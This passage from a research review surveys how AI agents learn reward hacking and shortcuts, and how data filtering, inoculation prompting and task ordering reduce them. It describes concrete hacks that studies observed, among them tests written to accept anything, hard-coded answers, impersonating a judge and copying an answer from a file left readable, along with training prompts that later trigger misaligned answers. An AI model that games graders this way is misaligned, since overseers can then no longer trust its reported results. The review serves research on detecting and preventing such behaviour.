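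Adding clean data afterwards had a similar limitation. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 helpful conversations. Misaligned answers nearly disappeared under ordinary prompts but were about ten times as frequent with the code-like prompt. Even then the rate was only 0.41%, so the later training had removed most of the misaligned answers.

These experiments used single responses rather than agent trajectories, and insecure code is not the same as a hack. Still, they show that a low hacking rate on ordinary tasks can be misleading. A better evaluation would include situations that resemble the hacked demonstrations, such as puzzles with no solution.

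### Asking for the hack during training

When developers cannot identify the hacked demonstrations, they can change the training prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added explicit requests for the unwanted behaviour to these prompts, then left them out when using the model. The idea is that a hack made on request can teach the model to follow instructions, so training is less likely to make it hack without being asked.

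They tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on Python solutions written to pass only the test shown in the prompt. The added instruction asked for code that would work on that test and fail on other inputs. All four versions of the instruction led to more correct solutions and fewer hacks than training without one. With two of them, the model solved more problems than before training, even though every demonstration was a hack. It could still learn useful things from the hacks, such as Python syntax and how to respond to a request.

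When half the demonstrations were correct, all the versions improved on the original model. Unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid the programming language C#, worked much worse, so the benefit does not come merely from training and test prompts being different.

The method also worked against a shortcut. Wichers and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews on data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings and other reviews always had lower ones. They reversed this pattern in the test data. Training with instructions that described the false pattern recovered most of the accuracy the model would otherwise have lost. An instruction about an irrelevant category, such as shoe size, was much less effective.

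Small changes in wording could greatly affect how well an instruction worked. In an experiment on models that agree too readily with users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct." Instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally gave better protection. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases tested, so developers can choose between instructions by testing them on the model before training. In the fifth case, the original model ignored the instructions, so this test could not be used to choose between them.

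Developers must know what behaviour to ask for, which makes the method less useful against hacks that nobody has noticed. Most demonstrations in an accidentally contaminated collection are honest, so the instruction to hack would usually be paired with a response that ignores it. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of task performance when they used the method on entirely clean data, but in one dataset it made the model worse at following instructions. Their coding data contained 0%, 50% or 100% hacks, so they did not test anything close to a collection with a few hacks among thousands of solutions.

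Inoculation can also make a model more likely to hack when told to. Qwen2.5-7B hacked more on request when trained with the inoculation instruction than without it, and it complied more often with harmful requests. Preliminary experiments suggested that longer training could also weaken inoculation's protection.

Khalifa and colleagues tried inoculation during reinforcement learning on the number puzzles. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked almost every time with the instruction and almost never without it. However, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's true reward fell early in training and only partly recovered, whereas removing the hacked traces beforehand preserved it. In later work on recontextualisation, Azarbal and colleagues also changed prompts during reinforcement learning, this time to reduce hacking.

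An instruction used in training can become a trigger for misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt describing the model as a malicious assistant. The model then gave mostly acceptable answers to general questions when it had no system prompt. But harmless prompts, including one describing it as a truth-seeking AI, brought back misaligned answers. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

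The effect was weaker when the model learned from its own responses, as it does in reinforcement learning. In an experiment with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when the inoculation prompt was repeated after training on its own responses, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. After training on its own responses, it gave no misaligned answers with a similar but harmless prompt or with one that had the opposite meaning. Qwen3-32B got no comparable benefit from training on its own responses. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

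Another approach is to change what a model has learned about hacking before it starts to hack. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then using reinforcement learning to train it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment.

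## What reinforcement learning does after training on demonstrations

Reinforcement learning after imitation could correct a bad habit, because the agent learns from the results of its own actions. It could also strengthen one. In the number puzzles of Khalifa and colleagues, hacks grew from a 1.2% share to become the main strategy of some models. The outcome depends on which behaviors the agent already tries and which ones earn reward.

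### How demonstrations set the starting odds

Reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that the agent tries. In a common method, the agent attempts each task several times and training compares the attempts. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, score attempt i as

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

Here r_i is the attempt's reward (1 for a pass and 0 for a failure), r̄ and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and attempts with negative scores less likely. If all eight attempts at a task fail, every score is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. A passing attempt scores about 2.6 if it is the only one that passes, but about 0.4 if seven pass. Training therefore reinforces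 a hack most strongly on hard tasks, where it may be the only attempt that passes.

The score applies to every step of an attempt, so a wasted step in a passing attempt is reinforced as much as the step that solved the task. This can even out over many attempts, but only if the agent sometimes passes without the wasted step. Yao and colleagues also added a small penalty for turns whose command and result closely resembled those of an earlier turn. Their agent then repeated itself less and performed better on average. A bonus for checking the result before finishing increased checking but did not improve performance.

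In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) report that their 8-billion-parameter Llama model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, the simulated laboratory, even after extensive reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Fine-tuning on a mixture that included expert demonstrations raised its success rate to 18%, and reinforcement learning then added another 20 percentage points.

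A simple model shows how the starting odds affect the speed of learning. Suppose an agent hacks with probability p, and the hack always passes. Otherwise it makes an honest attempt, which passes with probability q. If training follows the average reward directly, without dividing by σ_r, the log-odds of hacking grow at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\eta\,p(1-p)(1-q)$$

where η is the speed of learning. The factor p is there because the agent must try the hack before training can reward it. The factor 1 − q is there because a hack gains nothing over an honest attempt that also passes. Hacking that starts at 1% takes about 4.4 times as long to reach half of all attempts as hacking that starts at 5%, and hacking that starts at zero never grows. Raising q from 50% to 90% makes the takeover five times slower. Dividing by σ_r changes these figures but not their direction. In practice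 q also rises as the agent becomes more skilled, so hacking and honest ability are in a race.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses the phrase "rich-get-richer dynamics" in its analysis of how a model's starting point shapes reinforcement learning. Demonstrations are only one influence on that starting point. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that training on documents that merely discussed a model's tendency to hack could raise or lower its hacking (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*).

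Reinforcement learning can also remove a bad starting behaviour if the agent tries something that earns more reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model judging its solutions. In one experiment, they prompted the model to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower than with an ordinary prompt but peaked at about the same level, probably because correct solutions were easier to defend to the judge. A habit learned from demonstrations may be harder to remove than one caused by a prompt.

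### Cues that an agent creates for itself

Even with a correct reward, an agent can learn a shortcut from its own repeated behaviour. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. As the policy settles, the agent keeps following the same few paths. Some observations then predict reward only because the agent always arrives by the same route, and the policy may start to depend on them.

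One of their examples is a small maze. At the left end, the agent sees a green or purple signal, which then disappears. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal of the same colour at the right end, loses 1 point for reaching the other goal, and loses 0.1 points for each step. It always knows its location and can remember earlier observations.

The agent soon learns to take the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. Its location then shows which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal after its first move. The rule "on the upper path, go to the green goal" earns full reward as long as nothing pushes the agent off its path.

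Suau and colleagues define the problem through the difference between observing a situation and creating it. Let Φ(s) be the part of the situation s that the policy π uses, here the agent's location. Policy confounding occurs if, for some situation and action a,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a)\neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a)$$

or if the same difference appears in predictions of the next situation. The left side is the reward when the agent arrives by following its policy. The right side is the reward when something places it there, whatever the signal was. An agent that walks to the green goal under its usual policy always earns 1 point, because it must have seen a green signal. An agent placed there could earn 1 point or lose 1.

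To test this, they added ice that moved the agent from one path to the other. They trained agents with PPO, which learns only from the current policy's attempts. Reward in the icy maze rose at first, then fell as the agents settled on their preferred paths, although they still performed well in the original maze.

To check whether the policy was using the signal, the researchers also gave it the same history with the signal's colour switched and measured how much its choice of action changed. After 10,000 training steps, the switch had a strong effect near the goals, which showed that the agent had learned to remember the signal. The effect there had weakened by 30,000 steps and disappeared by 100,000, while the effect at the starting point had grown.

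Older or more varied experience helped. DQN, a method that also learns from stored attempts, kept performing well in the icy maze when it stored 100,000 experiences, but got worse when it stored only 10,000. Making 10% of its moves random prevented the decline even with the smaller store. PPO agents also kept the ability when random moves replaced 20% of their actions. In another maze, where the agent had to remember whether it had collected a key, random moves were not enough.

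The Pong agent in HackAtari followed a cue already in the game, whereas this agent created the cue through its own moves. Demonstrations could also create such a cue from the start. If an expert always takes the shortest path, location alone predicts every move after the first. Reinforcement learning that keeps rewarding those paths would then do little to teach the agent to remember the signal. However, Suau and colleagues used only simple grid worlds and did not combine demonstrations with reinforcement learning, so the size of this effect in coding agents or robots is unknown.

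### Starting from narrow or diverse demonstrations

Yao and colleagues tested how the starting point affects terminal agents, which complete tasks by typing commands. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on one of two sets of demonstrations. The narrow set had about 13,600 trajectories, mostly from two sources, in which agents almost never ran Python, ran tests or installed software. The diverse set had about 78,000 trajectories from more sources and covered these skills.

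They then applied reinforcement learning in a collection of artificial tasks called TermiGen, with a reward that gave partial credit:

$$r=0.5\times\text{share of tests passed}+0.5\times\mathbf{1}[\text{all tests passed}]$$

The last term is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. With reinforcement learning after the narrow demonstrations, the agent improved on the training tasks and on held-out tasks of the same kind, but got worse on out-of-distribution benchmarks. Its outputs became shorter during training. Yao and colleagues read its trajectories and found that it often passed some of the tests and then declared the task finished.

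Partial credit can make stopping early more common during training. Passing three of four tests earns a reward of 0.375, while passing all four earns 1. If no attempt in a group passes all four, one that passes three and stops may get the highest reward, so training makes such attempts more likely. An agent that lacks the skills to finish will often produce groups like this. If only complete success were rewarded, the same attempt would earn nothing.

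Reinforcement learning after training on the diverse demonstrations improved performance on the out-of-distribution benchmarks with either kind of reward. Yao and colleagues suggest that a wider range of skills lets the agent solve the training tasks properly, so it has less need for shortcuts. In the simple model above, this corresponds to a higher q.

The diverse set was also almost six times as large, so this comparison cannot separate variety from size. A different experiment with cleaner training tasks came closer to separating them by using a random sample of the diverse set that was the same size as the narrow set. The two gave similar performance immediately after fine-tuning, but the diverse sample gave much better performance after reinforcement learning. Variety therefore seems to matter for later generalisation, although this experiment did not measure hacking. The experiment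 also shows that scores taken before reinforcement learning may not reveal a difference between two sets of demonstrations.

Faulty checks probably contributed to the hacking too. When GPT-5.4 reviewed the TermiGen tasks, it judged only 10.1% to be free of defects and found that 51.4% had checks an agent could pass without doing the task. One task in TMax, a better collection, required an agent to recover scrolling text from a video. The agent's reconstruction scored 0.368 for similarity, below the required 0.85. The agent then copied the correct text from a file that the task's designers had left readable, and received full reward.

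Reinforcement learning can also improve performance on unfamiliar tasks. In another experiment, Yao and colleagues trained an agent only on debugging and system tasks, and its success rate on data-processing tasks rose from 29.2% to 47.7%. These tasks all used the same terminal and probably rewarded similar habits, such as inspecting files before changing them.

Transfer was worse in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where the environments had less in common: WebShop, the household simulator ALFWorld, SciWorld and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They compared two starting models, one with only a short round of reinforcement learning on WebShop and one that had also learned from demonstrations of WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. The table shows success rates (%) before and after reinforcement learning in a different environment.

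| Trained on | Tested on | Test environment in demonstrations? | Without demonstrations | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | 34.4 → 15.0 | 38.3 → 34.0 |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8 → 20.5 | 21.9 → 20.0 |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8 → 10.8 | 21.9 → 17.0 |
| WebShop | Sokoban | No | 12.5 → 12.8 | 14.1 → 9.0 |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | No | 12.5 → 14.0 | 14.1 → 9.8 |

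Demonstrations protected performance in the environments they covered but seem to have made it more fragile in Sokoban, which had no demonstrations. The evidence for fragility is weaker because it comes from a difference of a few percentage points in one environment.

The WebShop and ALFWorld demonstrations were the model's own attempts, and Liu and colleagues did not filter them for success. Given the model's success rates, most were probably failures. They still helped the model keep its abilities, so noisy demonstrations can be useful preparation for reinforcement learning.

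### When hacking takes over

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with deliberate loopholes that language models often learned to exploit without being told to. The amount and order of the training tasks can affect how quickly this happens.

In Kenton and colleagues' maths experiments, the model learned to persuade the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy on new problems fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text impersonating the judge or an opposing debater. Training the same model to criticise the solutions as well, a setup called debate, kept the judge reliable for longer.

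The researchers repeated the training on a random 20% of the problems. Reward on the training problems rose faster, and accuracy on new problems was lower. They conclude that smaller datasets lead to faster reward hacking. But the smaller dataset also sped up learning when the reward was for correct answers.

If the number of training steps stayed the same, the model saw each remaining problem about five times as often, which resembles training on redundant data. But the experiment changed the size of the dataset without adding copies, so it does not show what effect duplicates would have in a large dataset.

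Using the smaller dataset widened the gap between performance on training problems and on new ones much more when the reward came from correct answers than when it came from the judge. Kenton and colleagues infer that learning to fool a judge generalises more easily than learning maths. A phrase that impresses the judge may work on every problem, while each mathematical technique works on only some. A few hackable tasks could therefore disproportionately affect the rest of training.

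*SimHack* examines when hacking occurs in 325 training runs on programming problems. In most runs, the model could write the test function that the grader ran, so it could pass by writing a test that accepted anything. The study defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts are hacks.

A higher hacking rate before training did not always mean that hacking began earlier. The number of attempts per problem, the learning rate and the order of the problems also affected when it began. More attempts per problem could bring hacking forward, presumably because the model was more likely to find the hack. Hacking also began relatively early when training started with easy problems. *SimHack* suggests that this order leaves the hard problems until later, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks.

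Onset also varies by chance between runs with the same settings. The median onset of five real runs predicted the median of five others with an average error of 23.5%. A difference in onset between two single runs is therefore weak evidence that their settings caused it.

The researchers built a simulator to predict the onset without running the full training. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities S of a correct solution, a hack and any other result. After each batch of attempts B, it updates them roughly as follows:

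$$S_{t+1}\propto\alpha(B_t)\odot S_t+\beta(B_t)$$

The symbol ⊙ means that α multiplies each probability separately, strengthening or weakening existing tendencies. The term β adds new tendencies, including some that spread from other problems. In one of the problems with the strongest estimated spreading effect, the model hard-coded the expected answers for particular inputs.

With α and β fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the simulator predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11.3% across eight training set-ups. One set-up, with a low learning rate, had an error of exactly zero, probably because hacking never reached 50% in either the real or the simulated runs. Without it, the average error is about 12.9%, still well below the error from five real runs.

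The researchers also used the simulator to choose four orderings of the problems. In real training, these delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orderings. One of the standard orderings put the most hack-prone problems first, so the gain over a random order may be smaller. The delay gives developers more useful training before they have to stop, but it does not remove the loophole.

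Hacking can also spread to other kinds of misbehaviour. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), which Kenton and colleagues cite, found that reward hacking can lead to emergent misalignment, as insecure code did in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments. The reward hacking came from reinforcement learning, so filtering the demonstrations would not necessarily have prevented it.

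### Variety and reward-seeking

Most of the evidence so far favours variety. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant text, such as a description of a shopping page on a monitor, to the observations in about half of the training attempts. This raised the combined success rate in other environments by 5.7% to 33.4% for the model that had learned from demonstrations, compared with training without the extra text. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* reports that a more diverse set of problems kept a model exploring for longer. The model reached 50% accuracy on a mathematics competition within 150 training steps, compared with 220 when it trained on maths problems alone.

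Variety may also have a drawback. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, including seeking reward. A reward-seeking agent works out what the grader will reward and does that, even if the developers intended something else.

*Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Reward-seeking can start with a very low probability and still dominate after training if the environments are diverse enough. On a plot with logarithmic scales, the boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is nearly a straight line.

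The simple model from earlier roughly explains why. Suppose each environment has its own trick, which the agent initially tries 10% of the time. Reward-seeking works in every environment, but the agent initially tries it only 0.1% of the time. By the earlier formula, reward-seeking needs about 76 times as many updates as a trick does to become dominant. But if training time is split equally among N environments, reward-seeking gets N times as many updates as any single trick, so it becomes dominant first when there are more than about 76 environments. For small starting probabilities, halving the probability of reward-seeking roughly doubles the number of environments needed, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic plot. The calculation ignores competition between the strategies and assumes that what the agent learns in one environment transfers fully to the others.

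Doing the task as intended also earns reward in every environment with an accurate check, so variety should favour that too. Variety removes cues that hold in only some environments, such as a fixed camera angle or a familiar button name, but every environment has a grader. An agent that aims to complete the task and one that aims to satisfy the grader behave identically in training if only correctly completed tasks are rewarded, but the second earns more reward if some checks are faulty.

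Telling these agents apart requires a test in which the grader and the developers favour different behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) built one in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They trained models to believe that the grader favoured one behaviour and the users or developers another, then observed which preference the models followed. They compare the problem of separating the two motives to that of a game agent that learned to run to the right because the coin it was meant to collect was always at the right end of the level.

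They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. In a separate test, Apollo Research reports that training the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33% to 86%.

These results support the idea that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but they do not test the prediction about variety. The versions of o3 differed in how much training they received, and the experiment with gpt-oss-120b deliberately taught hacking. Kenton and colleagues provide more direct evidence about the proposed mechanism. They found that tricks that fooled the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. A proper test would train several copies of a model on the same demonstrations, give each the same amount of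 reinforcement learning in a different number of environments, and measure which copies followed the grader.

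## Experiments that remove noisy or repeated data

If noisy or repetitive demonstrations cause an agent's failures, removing them should reduce those failures. A fair test has to account for the other effects of deleting data. A smaller training set can mean fewer training steps, and a filter that keeps tidy runs may also keep more of the easy tasks. A good control deletes the same amount of data at random and trains for the same number of steps.

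Ordinary benchmarks can miss shortcuts, so researchers need a test that changes the misleading cue to show that cleaning removed one. Few cleaning studies include such a test. Khalifa and colleagues prevented hacking by deleting the hacked traces, but Azarbal and colleagues found that training on responses without any hacks could still teach hacking. Xing and colleagues weakened a misleading visual cue with bridge data, which adds demonstrations rather than removing them.

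### Tracing failures to demonstrations

In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) ranked robot demonstrations by their estimated effect on success. They first trained a policy on all the demonstrations and ran it 25 times on a real robot or 100 times in simulation. Each attempt received a return of +1 for success or −1 for failure.

They then estimated how the policy would change if one demonstrated step (s, a) counted slightly more in training. For a step (s′, a′) that the policy took in one of its own attempts, the change in log-probability is approximately

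$$\psi=-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(s,a)$$

Here ℓ is the loss on the demonstrated step, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive ψ means that the demonstrated step made the policy's action more likely. The score of a whole demonstration ξ adds up these effects over its steps and over the T steps of each of the m attempts:

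$$\Psi(\xi)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{R_i}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau_i}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\psi$$

Suppose a demonstration has a total effect of 0.5 on the actions in one successful attempt and 2 on those in one failed attempt. Its score is (0.5 − 2)/2 = −0.75, so it is a candidate for removal. The method doesn't require labels for good and bad demonstrations or retraining the policy with each demonstration left out in turn.

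In one real-robot task, the background colour was a misleading cue. The robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. The demonstrations showed both movements equally often, but each was more common against a particular background colour. In the test, the background was always white, the colour associated with horizontal pulling. The policy trained on all the data succeeded in 44% of attempts, and it often pulled horizontally even when another book was on top. After CUPID removed demonstrations, mainly horizontal pulls against white, the success rate rose to 84%.

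With 25 attempts per policy, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 100 experiments. The smaller dataset doesn't explain the gap either, since a filter that favoured predictable movements brought almost no improvement. These results support the idea that the skewed demonstrations caused the failures, but the test used only the white background. Testing with both colours would show whether the policy had learned to ignore the background or had just become more willing to pull vertically against white.

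In another task, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin, and the rest first picked it up and moved it. Agia and colleagues then changed the bin's weight distribution, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. The policies trained on CUPID's selections succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. The original policy's failures came more from a fragile method than from a misleading cue, because the robot could not see the change in weight.

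In that experiment, CUPID used failures under the changed conditions to identify the demonstrations responsible. It can therefore repair a weakness that developers have already encountered, but the results do not show that it protects against one they haven't.

### Filtering reasoning by its gradients

In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested data cleaning on a shortcut in language-model reasoning. They disguised the correct answer to each maths problem as a problem ID and left a similar hint in coding tasks. During reinforcement learning, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to use these hints while writing plausible solutions. The researchers stopped training before this behaviour became dominant, sampled new responses to the training problems, and kept those with correct answers. They then had to separate real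 solutions from copied answers.

For each response, the GRIFT filter computes a gradient, which describes how training on that response would change a small set of parameters added to five of the model's layers. It compresses each gradient into a short vector and sorts the vectors into two clusters. A reviewer, which was a language model in the experiments, inspects 16 responses near the centre of each cluster to decide which cluster contains the hacks. The researchers discarded responses close to the hacking cluster and fine-tuned the model on the rest.

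The table shows the percentage of test problems the model solved when the hint was correct, and the percentage it solved regardless of whether the hint was correct.

| Training | Maths, correct hint | Maths, either hint | Code, correct hint | Code, either hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering and fine-tuning | 42.0 | 30.5 | 49.5 | 19.6 |
| Random selection of correct answers | 45.8 | 32.0 | 54.6 | 15.9 |
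| GRIFT's selection | 45.7 | 37.1 | 32.8 | 23.3 |
| Training without hints | – | 48.4 | – | 36.5 |

In the coding tasks, the share of answers that depended on a correct hint fell from about 30% to 10% with GRIFT but rose to 39% with random selection. In maths, GRIFT reduced the share only from 11.5% to 8.6%. Because the test changed the hint, these results are direct evidence that the filter reduced reliance on the shortcut, though the model remained well behind one trained without hints.

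GRIFT became less accurate once hacks made up more than 90% of the responses, because its clustering method tends to form groups of similar size. GRIFT might have the same difficulty when only 1% of responses are hacks. Wang and colleagues worked with single responses, so the method remains untested on long agent trajectories.

### Stalls and near-copies in robot data

The remaining studies mostly measure performance on ordinary benchmarks, so they show whether cleaning helps but provide little evidence about shortcuts. *SCIZOR* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) removes individual moments from robot demonstrations, using one filter for stalled segments and another for near-copies.

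The method finds stalls with a network trained to estimate which of five ranges contains the time between two frames of a demonstration. It applies this network to two-second segments and penalizes those that show less than two seconds' worth of progress. For example, a segment with an estimated half a second of progress gets a penalty of 1.5 seconds. The method spreads this penalty over the steps in the segment and combines each step's score with the average for the whole demonstration. Steps that score above a fixed threshold don't count in training.

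To find near-copies, they converted each two-second segment into a list of numbers that described both the video and the robot's actions. They then grouped similar segments and, within each group, removed those almost identical to another. Including the actions matters because two scenes can look alike but require different movements.

They compared the filters with random deletion on three datasets. RoboMimic is a simulated benchmark with demonstrations from operators of differing skill. Sirius-Fleet is a real-robot dataset that mixes a policy's own attempts with human corrections. The third is a mixture from Open X-Embodiment. They trained on each version of a dataset for the same number of steps. The table shows average success rates, rounded to whole percentages. The methods in the last four rows all removed the same share of a given dataset.

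| Training data | RoboMimic | Sirius-Fleet | Open X-Embodiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 57 | 48 | 20 |
| Random deletion | 55 | 45 | 21 |
| Near-copies removed | 48 | 63 | 22 |
| Stalls removed | 61 | 64 | 25 |
| Both filters | 62 | 80 | 28 |
| *Share removed* | *30* | *8* | *16* |

Removing stalls helped in all three datasets. Zhang and colleagues write that removing near-copies also helped on its own, but in RoboMimic it did worse than random deletion. At SCIZOR's usual threshold, only 0.3% of RoboMimic counted as near-copies. To remove 30%, the filter had to delete many segments that were merely similar, which may have included common movements the robot needed to practise. In Sirius-Fleet, removing near-copies helped about as much as removing stalls.

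The large improvement in Sirius-Fleet came from removing only 8% of the data. The faults the stall filter found most often were slow motion, failed grasps and pauses. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that the policy trained on all the data tended to pause or move back and forth after a failure, whereas the one trained on cleaned data quickly tried again. The pausing resembles the behavior of driving policies that learned to stay stopped from recordings of stationary cars, but nobody tested whether the robot stayed still because it had already been still. The simulated Open X-Embodiment tests also did not vary the lighting or textures.

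Agia and colleagues found that repetition was harmless in RoboMimic's Lift task. About 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance, but a policy trained on a larger, highly redundant set also succeeded every time. In the Square task, which requires more precision, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. Filtering helped in a two-armed transport task and in tying a knot, where some demonstrations seem to have harmed the policy.

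Demonstrations that people rated higher also did not always produce better policies. A competing filter chose demonstrations with higher human ratings than CUPID's, but the policies trained on CUPID's choices performed as well or better.

### Loops in coding agents

Coding agents also get stuck, for example by reading the same file again and again. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected runs in which a student model started the task and a stronger expert took over at a random turn. From the runs that passed their tests, they discarded any in which the agent took exactly the same action three times in a row or used file-reading commands at least 20 times in a row.

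For a student with 7 billion parameters, the filter removed 8.5% of the runs. Training on the rest raised the student's score on SWE-bench Lite from 13.3% to 17%. Training with the loops left in lowered it to 11%, so a small share of passing runs seems to have turned a gain into a loss. For a 32-billion-parameter student, the filter removed 3.6% of the runs, and leaving them in lowered the score on SWE-bench Verified from 40.0% to 36.4%. This difference of 18 tasks in 500 could be due to chance.

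The results for the larger student do not support the obvious explanation, that the students learned to loop. GPT-5 sorted the unsuccessful runs by cause, and its percentages correspond to about 29 runs stuck in a loop after training with the filter and 22 after training without it. The loops in the training data may have done harm in another way, for example by taking up training that could have gone to more useful steps.

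Lauffer and colleagues also found that training on too many trajectories from the same task reduced performance. This result is consistent with the theory that repetition crowds out other data.

### Selecting a tenth of the passing runs

Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Prime*, used much stricter selection. They started with 32,161 passing runs by one teacher model and kept about 10%. Their first stage scores each run on five criteria:

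- The agent inspects the project before its first edit and runs a check after its last.
- Its tool calls seldom fail.
- It never repeats a call with the same arguments immediately.
- It does not read the fix in the project's history before editing.
- Its changes are no larger than the developers' own fix.

They also grouped similar issues and chose the best runs from each group, so the selection would cover different kinds of problems. In the second stage, a language model divided each run into segments and rated them from 0 to 10 for usefulness and risk. Segments rated below 7 stayed in the text as context but did not count towards the loss. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each of three student models solved.

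| Training data | Qwen3-30B | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2 | 40.4 | 44.8 |
| All passing runs | 36.8 | 41.4 | 51.0 |
| Random 10% | 26.6 | 39.6 | 41.2 |
| Best 10% | 34.6 | 43.6 | 50.2 |
| Best 10%, weak segments masked | 39.6 | 51.4 | 53.2 |

The comparison between the best 10% and a random 10% of runs is close to the experiment that Sahoo and colleagues proposed for their Lucky Passes. The selected runs were better demonstrations, by 4 to 9 percentage points. But the selection also favoured variety and small code changes, so a better working process may explain only part of the advantage.

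Training on the best 10% of the data gave roughly the same result as training on the full dataset. The other 90% contained most of the badly conducted runs, but including it did no consistent harm. Zheng and colleagues kept the training settings the same but do not report the number of steps. If each model made the same number of passes through its data, the models trained on the full dataset received about ten times as many updates, which could have made up for the lower quality of their data.

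The improvement over the full collection came from masking weak segments, but the effect of the threshold is hard to explain. Qwen3-Coder-30B scored 50.2% with no masking, 46.8% with segments rated below 5 masked, 53.2% with a threshold of 7, and 47.0% with a threshold of 9. If weak segments were harmful, masking only the worst should not have lowered the score. Some of these differences may be variation between runs. Zheng and colleagues also chose the threshold using this model and benchmark, so the 53.2% is somewhat optimistic. This problem affects the other models' results less, and all three also improved on SWE-Bench Pro.

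The trained agents repeated themselves less and needed fewer turns. On SWE-Bench Pro, the method gave the best results in all four programming languages. None of the tests changed a cue shared by the training runs, so they do not show whether the agents relied less on shortcuts.

### Better steps or harder tasks

A filter can only choose from runs that the teacher completes successfully. *From Patches to Trajectories* instead uses the developers' fix to guide how each demonstration is built. A language model first lists what an agent would have to discover before it could write the fix. The teacher, which never sees the fix, then proposes several ten-step continuations. A program may rewrite one step in a continuation to steer it towards a missing fact, but a check rejects the new step if it relies on anything the agent has not yet seen. The method keeps the shortest continuation that makes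 enough progress, adds its first half to the trajectory and repeats. Only trajectories that end with a passing fix enter the training set.

A 32-billion-parameter student trained on one of the two teachers' trajectories with ordinary outcome filtering scored 39.6% on SWE-bench Verified. It scored 42.4% when trained on the same number of guided trajectories and 50.4% when trained on the full guided set. Across all combinations of student, teacher and benchmark, guided trajectories raised scores by 0.6 to 2.8 points at equal size and by 7.0 to 10.8 points with the full set.

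Most of the improvement therefore came from additional demonstrations, including many for tasks that the teacher could not solve unaided. Under ordinary filtering, 65% to 70% of the tasks contributed no demonstrations because the teacher never passed them. The comparison at equal size does not isolate the effect of cleaner steps either, because the guided sample was drawn at random from a set that included these harder tasks.

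Two further tests came closer to isolating the quality of the steps. When the researchers chose at random between equally effective continuations instead of taking the shortest, the trajectories became 7% longer and the student's score fell from 50.4% to 48.8%, a small drop that may be due to chance. When they removed the check for unsupported steps, in which the agent acts on information it could not yet have, the score fell to 43.2%. Demonstrations with such steps therefore seem much more harmful than slightly long ones.

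Simply masking actions that led to tool errors, the approach used in SWE-Lego, raised scores by at most one point in the same comparisons.

*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares filtering agents' runs by behaviour with filtering them by outcome. The agents had to improve a small language model within a time limit by finding data, training the model and testing it. The behaviour filter removed runs with known bad habits, such as repeatedly changing the training method without examining any failures. The outcome filter removed runs in which the final model had not improved. The researchers also removed runs in which the agent cheated.

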